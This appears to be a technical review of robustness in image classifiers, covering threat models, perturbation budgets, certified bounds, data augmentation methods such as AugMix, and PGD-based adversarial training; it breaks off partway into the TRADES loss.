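# Limits of data augmentation, adversarial training and uncertainty estimation for neural network robustness

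## Robustness claims and how they are measured

A neural network is robust if it keeps working when its inputs differ from the ones its developers trained and tested it on. Most research on robustness has been on image classifiers, networks that learn from labelled photographs to sort new ones into a fixed list of classes. Such a network can classify nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still fail on a blurred one, or on one that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. The standard techniques for addressing these failures are data augmentation, adversarial training and uncertainty estimation. Judging what any of them achieves requires knowing what a robustness claim means and what kind of test or proof can support it.

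### What a classifier computes

An image reaches the network as a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network turns them into one score per class, called a logit. A logit can have any size, positive or negative, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A further step, the softmax function, converts the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

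pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People often read the largest value as the network's confidence, but the formula does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.67 are right 67% of the time. A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right.

Most results in the field come from two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. ImageNet has larger images, and its standard classification task has 1,000 classes. A network's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly.

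### The form of a robustness claim

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, begin with the everyday meaning of the word, stable performance when the input varies, and find it too vague to test. It specifies neither the variations nor the loss of performance that users can accept. Their refined definition adds both, as a "domain of potential changes" and a tolerance level. In symbols, for images x with correct labels y drawn from a distribution D:

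Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in S(x) ] ≤ δ

Here f(x′) is the predicted class, S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the claim covers, and δ is the highest error rate that the claim allows.

A robustness claim needs S(x), δ and D to be meaningful. If S(x) contains every possible image, no useful classifier can satisfy the claim, because a photograph of a cat could be replaced with one of a truck. If S(x) contains only x, the claim is about ordinary accuracy. Without δ, a network that fails on nine in ten altered images qualifies as well as one that fails on one in a hundred. Without D, nobody knows which images to test. The right δ depends on the use. Ben Braiek and Khomh expect a model that supports clinical decisions to need a much tighter tolerance than a spam filter.

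Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set two tolerances, one for the error under attack and one for the error on clean inputs. The set of allowed inputs, S(x), normally includes the unaltered image, so the worst-case error can't be lower than the clean error, and the clean tolerance matters only if it is stricter than the tolerance under attack. In practice it usually should be stricter, since most images a system receives don't come from attackers.

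When the changes do come from an attacker, S is part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, what they know and what they may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claimed defence is usually either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. It also recommends assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because developers cannot count on keeping a method secret. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, because a hidden trigger planted during training and a printed patch that degrades a camera's performance pose different risks even if both attacks have an 80% success rate.

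### Norms and budgets

For images, researchers usually define S(x) by a distance. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single number in the image moves. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance that the threat model allows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the budgets that most papers now use: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8. Perturbations within these budgets should not change the correct label.

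The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow different sets of changes, and neither set contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Moving all of them by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, an attacker who uses the whole ℓ2 budget on a single number can move it by about 127/255, far past the ℓ∞ limit.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when someone attacks it under a stated threat model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected robust accuracy figures from RobustBench for 186 models, the newest from 2024. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four. The most robust model in each category is a version of MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues.

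| Test images (D) | Allowed change (S) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On the same CIFAR-10 images, the best robust accuracy differs by 12 points between norms. With the same norm and budget, going from ten classes to a hundred lowers it by 30 points. The networks differ somewhat in size from row to row, but the spread is wide enough that "75% robust" is meaningless unless D and S are specified.

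Researchers restrict attacks to small changes for convenience, and few defend this restriction as realistic. Carlini and colleagues call such a threat model "highly limited". Someone disguising malware, for instance, has no reason to keep the change small as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues argue that the model is still worth studying because a network that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Croce and colleagues similarly consider robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

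### Attacks, corruptions, shifts and unknown classes

An attacker picks the worst member of S(x) for each image, with the particular network in view. Fog and camera shake do not. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore define corruption robustness as an average. With C a collection of corruptions and c one of them, it is

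average over c in C of Pr[ f(c(x)) = y ]

Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. These changes are often visible, unlike the attacks in the table above.

An average over random trials can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone searching for it deliberately may find it quickly. Worst-case testing is therefore useful even where nobody has a motive to attack. A method that fails against deliberate attacks can also still improve average performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that other researchers had already bypassed, and found that it still made predictions substantially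 steadier under everyday changes such as slight movements and tilts.

Under distribution shift, D itself changes. A developer may collect photographs of traffic signs where it rarely snows and then sell the system somewhere with hard winters. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or its patients may change. Ben Braiek and Khomh use the term broadly enough to include attacks, but limiting it to differences between training data and data in use that nobody designed to fool the model separates shift from attacks. A claim about robustness to shift has to name the new distributions it covers. Specifying a distance around each original image is not enough, because a photograph of a snowy sign need not be an altered copy of any photograph in the training set.

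Error rate is uninformative for inputs from classes the classifier was not trained to recognize, because it is always 100%. For a photograph of a teapot, none of a CIFAR-10 classifier's ten classes is correct, yet softmax still assigns them probabilities that sum to 1. Users need a warning about such inputs, so the useful measures are how often the system flags them as out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind not represented in the training data, and how often it wrongly flags ordinary images.

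### Measured and certified robustness

Computing robust accuracy exactly requires finding the worst x′ in S(x) for every test image. Croce and colleagues point out that this is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so researchers run attacks instead. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the network's error fastest. The best known, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed set after each one. A successful attack proves that the network fails on that image, but the network may also fail on images where the attack was unsuccessful, because a better attack may exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that later work can only lower.

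*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven published defences. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal", since the defender would have to show that no attack succeeds. They also say that an attack must stay within the limits of the defence's stated claim to refute it. If a defence claims robustness to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 does not refute that claim when its ℓ2 size exceeds 1.5, though users may well decide that the defence is less useful than they thought.

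Certified accuracy, the share of test images with a correct prediction and a proof that no allowed change can alter it, is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. The proof must show that the logit of the correct class exceeds all others for every x′ in S(x). The simplest way to check this is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the image with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer to get a lower and an upper bound on every logit. The proof is complete if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. The intervals also cover outputs that no image in S(x) can produce, so the check may fail on an image where the network is robust.

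The gap between the bounds depends heavily on training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The first, trained on attacks, kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their verifier, which is stronger than plain intervals, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The second, trained to be provably robust, kept 36.69% under attack and had proofs for 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 53.69% against 73.55% for the first. Ten images are a small sample, and a missing proof is not evidence of weakness. Croce and colleagues consider attack results the tighter bound in most cases. Still, only the second network has proofs of robustness, which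 future attacks cannot overturn.

The gap between certified and empirical robust accuracy also looks large for ℓ2 perturbations. An ensemble method in *CEAR* (2026) certifies 51% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, while MeanSparse reaches 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. These results come from different networks, and other methods may certify more.

### Assurance concerns and assurance cases

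An assurance concern is a way a system might fail, or a property it must have, for which someone needs evidence. Each concern needs its own evidence, so a single robustness figure should not decide whether a system is deployed. An assurance case brings the evidence together. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that, under the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an assurance case consists of a top-level claim, an argument for it, the underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. Engineers often draw these arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation, whose standard limits the conclusion to "a defined application in a defined environment", according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025).

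*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* mentions a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Suppose a factory connects such a component to a camera and uses it to stop a robot. The top claim is that the robot never moves while a worker is within reach. Two narrower claims support it: the component misses workers no more often than a stated rate, and the robot stops in time once it receives the signal. Evidence for the miss rate might come from test images taken in the factory hall, including dim and blurred ones, on the assumption that nobody tries to fool the camera. The factory then has evidence about poor light. If it later learns that a printed pattern on a jacket can hide the wearer from the component, it has a new concern that these tests do not address.

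*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that calculations that ignore use outside the intended scope make a system look safer than it is. Proofs have the same weakness. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) considers a system steered by a neural network, with a mathematical certificate that the system will stay out of a given set of unsafe states. If the surroundings change after deployment and create another unsafe region, the certificate may not cover it, and the network may steer the system into that region because it was never trained to avoid it.

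### What the three techniques try to do

In data augmentation, developers add altered copies of their images, such as crops, mirror images or noisy versions, to the training data so that the inputs a network receives in use are more like its training examples. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) also recommends augmentation where real examples would be too costly or dangerous to collect.

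Adversarial training builds the worst case into learning itself. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce its average loss L, a numerical penalty for wrong answers. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average over D of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

An attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the network then trains on the altered image. Because the attack may miss the worst x′, this procedure reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Melis and colleagues note. The developer must also choose S before training begins.

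Uncertainty estimation attaches a measure of doubt to each prediction, without necessarily changing the predicted class. The surrounding system can then discard doubtful predictions or pass them to a person. In this setting, the robustness claim is that the error stays below δ on the inputs that the system answers. The claim must also specify the minimum share of inputs that the system answers, because a classifier could otherwise avoid all errors by declining every input.

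## Data augmentation and the corruptions it covers

Data augmentation changes the training images and leaves the design of the network alone. In the basic procedure, a program takes a training image x with label y, draws a transformation t at random from a collection that the developer has chosen, applies it, keeps the label and trains the network on the pair (t(x), y). A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after mirroring, cropping or a rotation by ten degrees, so the network meets many versions of it over the course of training. With p for the distribution of transformations, training solves

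min over θ of the average over D and over t from p of L(f(t(x)), y)

Adversarial training takes a maximum over t, but this formula takes an average, so a rare but very damaging transformation has little influence on what an augmented network learns.

Data augmentation should use only transformations that preserve the label. Rotation is harmless for most photographs of animals but can turn a handwritten 6 into a 9. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu et al., 2019) illustrates a subtler failure, in which changing a bird's colours makes it look like a bird of another class.

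### AugMix and related methods

Networks tend to memorize the particular alterations in their training set, and AugMix counters this with variety. Long chains of alterations give variety too, but they soon make an image unrecognizable. AugMix instead blends several short chains with the original image:

1. Draw three random weights that add up to 1.
2. Make three altered copies of the image. For each, apply a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels), with random strengths where the operation allows it.
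3. Add the three copies together pixel by pixel, using the weights.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and output m times the original plus (1 − m) times the blend.

The program runs this procedure twice for each training image. The network then produces three sets of class probabilities: p₀ for the original, and p₁ and p₂ for the two altered versions. A consistency term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far they disagree. With M as the average of the three,

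JS = ⅓ [ KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M) ], where KL(p ‖ M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / Mᵢ)

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on the original and on one altered version but 0.3 on the other. Then M is (0.7, 0.3) and JS is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If all three outputs agreed, it would be zero. The full training loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS

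where λ sets the weight of the consistency term. The label y enters only through the original image. The altered versions affect training by pulling the three outputs together, which departs from the basic procedure of training on (t(x), y).

Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part of AugMix contributes on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption. A standard network misclassified 26.9% of the images. Training on single random chains lowered the error to 17.0%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 14.7%. Mixing without the consistency term gave 13.1%, and the complete method gave 11.2%. Combining AugMix with Mixup, which averages pairs of training images, raised the error to 13.3%.

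Related methods differ mainly in what they add to the images. AutoAugment searches for a combination of operations that gives high accuracy on clean images. RandAugment uses the same operations but avoids most of the search by tuning a single strength for all of them. *PixMix* (2021) mixes in structurally complex pictures, specifically fractals and feature visualizations (synthetic images that show what parts of a network respond to). Noise training methods include Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a square patch, and ANT, which adds noise from a distribution learned through an adversarial procedure. The comparisons below also include Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in other visual styles, and DeepAugment, which distorts an image's representation inside a neural network.

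### ImageNet-C and the measured gains

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar ones. AugMix therefore leaves out contrast, brightness and similar operations, along with all noise and blur.

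Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's error on each by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c at severity s, with E as the error rate,

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A score of 70 means that the network makes, on average, 70% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassifies 70% of the images. A network can also lower its mCE by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version that subtracts the clean error from both sums, and on this measure they found negligible progress from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNets.

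AugMix set the record on this benchmark in 2019. It lowered the mCE of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 80.6 to 68.4 and also reduced clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. AutoAugment, without the operations that overlap with the test corruptions, reached an mCE of 72.7. Stylized-ImageNet reached 73.3 but raised clean error to 27.2%. Combining AugMix with Stylized-ImageNet lowered mCE to 64.9. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut the average error of four network designs from 29.0% to 12.5%. Much larger networks have since done better, but these results remain useful as controlled comparisons of training methods on the same network.

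Comparing mCE values between papers is less reliable. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, nearly four points better than the baseline in the AugMix experiments, although both networks had a clean error of 23.9%. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) note in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that results can depend on details as small as whether the program corrupts images in memory or loads them from compressed files.

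A model's ImageNet-C score also depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. Seven of the 15 are noise or blur, so a method that helps only with those can still improve results on nearly half the benchmark. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations.

### Why the gains are local

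Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and tested them on images with uniform noise, which shifts pixel values by random amounts within a fixed range. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but the networks' accuracy on uniform noise was at chance level, about 6% in their 16-class task. In earlier work on blur, which Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize, training on one type of blur also did not prepare a network for others, and training on several could slightly lower its performance.

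These experiments show that gains can fail to carry over, but AugMix improved results on corruptions outside its training set. Mintun and colleagues investigated why the two cases differ. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained networks on overlaid copies of images altered in a single way, then tested them on motion blur. Shifts and other geometric changes helped considerably, but colour changes did not help. None of the training sets contained motion blur, but several overlaid, shifted copies of an image look like a blurred one.

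To measure this kind of resemblance, they took a network trained with only default augmentation and recorded the activity of its last hidden layer, f̂. A transformation t then has the description

f(t) = average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

which captures how t typically changes the network's internal representation. Their minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average description to the nearest transformation in a large sample A from the method:

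d = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

The minimum distance is used because networks evidently need only a few similar examples. When networks were trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. The distance between the averages of the two collections grew steadily as that share fell, so it did not predict the error.

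Mintun and colleagues then built 512 augmentation schemes, one for each subset of nine basic operations, and trained networks with them. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Including solarization, which inserts bright pixels, brought a scheme closer to impulse noise, and including horizontal shifts brought it closer to motion blur. The measure worked poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness varies so much between images.

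If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither the augmentations nor the old benchmark. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and chose the ten most distant from ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that the new set was about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network trained with default augmentation. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. The new benchmark, ImageNet-C̄, includes checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, not divided by AlexNet's errors.

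| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
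| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its advantage, and the losses differed widely. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C, yet AugMix kept more than half of its gain on the new corruptions and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. Someone choosing between them from the old benchmark alone would have had no reason to prefer either. (The last three rows come from networks with somewhat different training settings, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little.)

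Even the new averages depend on a few corruptions. Every method did better than the baseline on a fine-grained "blue" noise, while only AutoAugment did well on the checkerboard. Without these two corruptions, the average errors would be 57.4% for the baseline, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on a single-frequency wave pattern, but by only about two points on one of the two sparkle corruptions.

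The new corruptions do not seem to be harder overall. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as their design or training data. Three of them did better on the new set, and the other two were at most about a point worse.

Their results also show that training on one corruption helps with similar ones, that a small share of similar examples is enough, and that adding unrelated operations does little harm. A broad collection of alterations is therefore more likely than a narrow one to contain something close to an unforeseen corruption, but it is hard to check that it does. Mintun and colleagues compare this to a learning problem in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. On that view, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, and developers need a separate set of dissimilar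 corruptions that they don't consult while designing the method.

### The frequency account

A complementary explanation is based on how finely a corruption varies across the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image, like gradual lighting, and high-frequency patterns change from pixel to pixel, like fine noise. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) relates corruption robustness to these frequencies and to trade-offs between them.

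Hendrycks and colleagues used their test on CIFAR-10 networks. They added one wave pattern to all the test images, recorded the error, and repeated this for each of 32 × 32 patterns. An ordinary network was robust to low-frequency patterns, but its error exceeded 80% at high frequencies. Training with Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, did not fix this weakness. A network trained with AugMix remained robust at low frequencies and was far more robust than the ordinary network at middle and high ones.

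Individual results from Mintun and colleagues suggest that noise training can make a network better at handling high-frequency noise but worse at handling low-frequency noise. ANT lowered the error on blue noise, which is concentrated at high frequencies, from 68.6% to 35.8%, but raised the error on brown noise, which is concentrated at low frequencies, from 37.5% to 41.0%. Patch Gaussian had a similar effect on CIFAR-10, lowering the error on blue noise from 42.9% to 9.0% and raising it on brown noise from 27.2% to 30.1%. Averaging the blue and brown noise results would show a large improvement and hide the loss. The loss could matter more than the improvement for a system that works mostly in mist or changing light.

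Frequency does not explain every result. Mintun and colleagues treat it as separate from visual resemblance, and attribute AutoAugment's good result on checkerboards to the empty regions that its shifts and rotations leave behind. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method, so developers have to measure them again for each new system.

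### Natural shifts and web-scale training

All the corruptions so far come from a program that alters existing photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to such artificial shifts predicts robustness to natural ones, in which the test images differ without being altered this way. They compared many networks trained for ImageNet and controlled for clean accuracy, since a more accurate network usually does better on any test. Robustness to artificial shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Special training methods often failed to help with natural shifts, and only training on more diverse data improved results on several of these shifts.

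Other researchers had reached a more favourable conclusion about artificial corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both conclusions could be right, because a gain on artificial corruptions should carry over to a natural change if the two look alike, but not otherwise. They did not test this explanation on real-world images.

Image networks are now trained on enormous web collections and do very well on ImageNet-C, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it is no longer a meaningful test for these networks. LAION, a family of such collections, already contains blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, and searches for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions readily turn up examples. Web data can in effect act as a very broad augmentation that nobody designed, so a high score may show that the network has seen the corruption before. The scores therefore may not support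 the idea that scale solves the problem, which grew out of the result on diverse data.

Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to be common on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and a third shifts strips of the image and its colour channels ("glitched"). The other three overlay geometric shapes, small image patches ("stickers") or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five strengths, and the task is to choose among 16 broad classes, such as dog or boat. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

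Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two multimodal language models and 19 people. Some of the results were:

| Model or observer | ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy | Glitched | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 67.5% | 70.8% | 53.4% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 88.6% | 57.3% | 69.8% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% | 20.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1% | 65.1% | 36.5% |
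| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2% | 46.2% | 38.1% |
| Best human observer | – | 55.2% | 78.7% | 35.7% |
| Average human observer | – | 47.0% | 71.0% | 29.1% |

The ImageNet column shows accuracy over 1,000 classes, so it understates the drop. With the same 16 classes for both, ViT-H classified 99.8% of clean images correctly and 57.3% of distorted ones. Part of that drop is by design, because Li and colleagues made the strongest level of each distortion severe enough that either people or a mid-sized network could only guess.

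Familiarity with the test clearly doesn't fully explain the strong networks' scores. EVA-G scored more than three times as high as ResNet-50 on distortions that were probably new to both, and it beat the best human observer overall. Web data may not explain the whole advantage either, because the networks also differ in size and design. A mid-sized network trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%, while a similar one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, though the two also divide the image into patches of different sizes. The high scores on stickers also call for some caution, because the stickers hide about two thirds of the object even at the lowest strength, and Li and colleagues suspect that the networks recognize some images from the visible background.

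They also trained ViT-H on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions, which raised its average accuracy from about 57% to about 88%. Accuracy improved on every distortion, and on vertical lines it rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. The distorted images therefore contained enough information to classify most of them. Augmentation with the right distortions produced accuracy that web-scale pretraining had not, the same local effect seen in the small networks.

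Scale has therefore made the old list of corruptions much less of a problem, but it doesn't guarantee good performance on a new list. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), published in August, still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. It reports that, under both Gaussian noise and fog, features that withstand the corruption become scarcer in the deeper layers of a network, and its method tries to repair the weak parts directly.

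### Augmentation against attackers

Random alterations seldom include the one an attacker would pick. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, concludes from earlier studies that methods that help with corrupted images typically do not defend strongly against attacks. Several papers had nonetheless reported that newer forms of augmentation improved adversarial robustness.

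Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that those papers always combined the new method with classical augmentation (flips, crops, rotations and small colour changes). They therefore trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each method alone and with classical augmentation added. Besides Mixup and Cutout, they tested CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and Manifold Mixup, which blends the network's internal representations of two images. A fifth method, tested only on CIFAR-10, replaced training images with synthetic ones from a diffusion model. They varied the share of altered images from 10% to 100% and attacked the trained models with 100 steps of PGD.

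Used alone, Mixup, Manifold Mixup and CutMix made the network considerably easier to attack than no augmentation did, and Cutout made it slightly easier. Synthetic images alone helped slightly. Classical augmentation gave a large improvement by itself, and every newer method did better when combined with it. The results also depended on the share of altered images, especially when the newer methods were used alone, so a result at one share is a poor guide to results at another.

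To look for reasons, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues first measured how often a network's prediction changed at random points a fixed distance from a test image, and found that networks with less stable predictions were also easier to attack. They then compared the augmented images with "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person and that attackers can exploit. Such patterns were the nearest match for 53% of Mixup images and 54% of CutMix images, against 13% with classical augmentation. This share was only loosely related to robustness, since it was higher for the synthetic images (39%) than for Cutout (28%) even though the synthetic images gave the more robust network.

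Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose small budgets for these comparisons, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 1/255 in ℓ∞, that were just large enough to reveal differences between the methods. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their CIFAR-10 plots show error rates above 99% for every method, including classical augmentation. Melis and colleagues' attack-trained network kept about 42% accuracy at that budget under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

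## Adversarial training, its results and its cost

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered by an attack that is computed against the network as it learns, rather than on the randomly altered images used in augmentation. When an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained networks classify about three quarters of attacked images correctly, while networks trained with augmentation alone classify almost none correctly. The adversarially trained networks need far more computation and data than ordinary networks, and they make more mistakes on clean images.

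Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard min-max form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The inner problem is to find the worst allowed change to an input, and the outer problem is to train the model against it. If the worst-case loss came close to zero, almost no allowed attack could succeed, whatever method the attacker used. In practice, researchers solve both problems only approximately.

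### One training step

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with PGD. One training step on a batch of images runs as follows:

1. For each image x, pick a random starting point x′ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers in x′, and move each number by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into S(x). In ℓ∞, this means clipping every number that has moved more than ε from its original value.
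4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the network's parameters to lower its loss on the altered images, using the original labels.

With Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 are

x′ ← Π[ x′ + α · sign(∇ L(f(x′), y)) ]

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Suppose a colour value is 100 and the random start moves it to 103. If every step raises it, it goes to 105, then 107, and then stays at 108, because the projection undoes any further increase.

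Step 5 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. Under Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, this shortcut still lowers the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neural networks meet neither condition, so the support for the shortcut comes from experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

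The method also relies on PGD coming close to the worst change. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different changes with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that rare, far more damaging changes could exist.

Training on attacks that need less computation can fail to make a network robust. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step. When large alterations were allowed, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle only the narrow set of alterations it produces and had no robustness to PGD. Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. Small networks for handwritten digits could learn the task with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same digit for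 every image.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from these experiments had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The wide version of the network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

### The TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors under attack into two parts:

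robust error = clean error + boundary error

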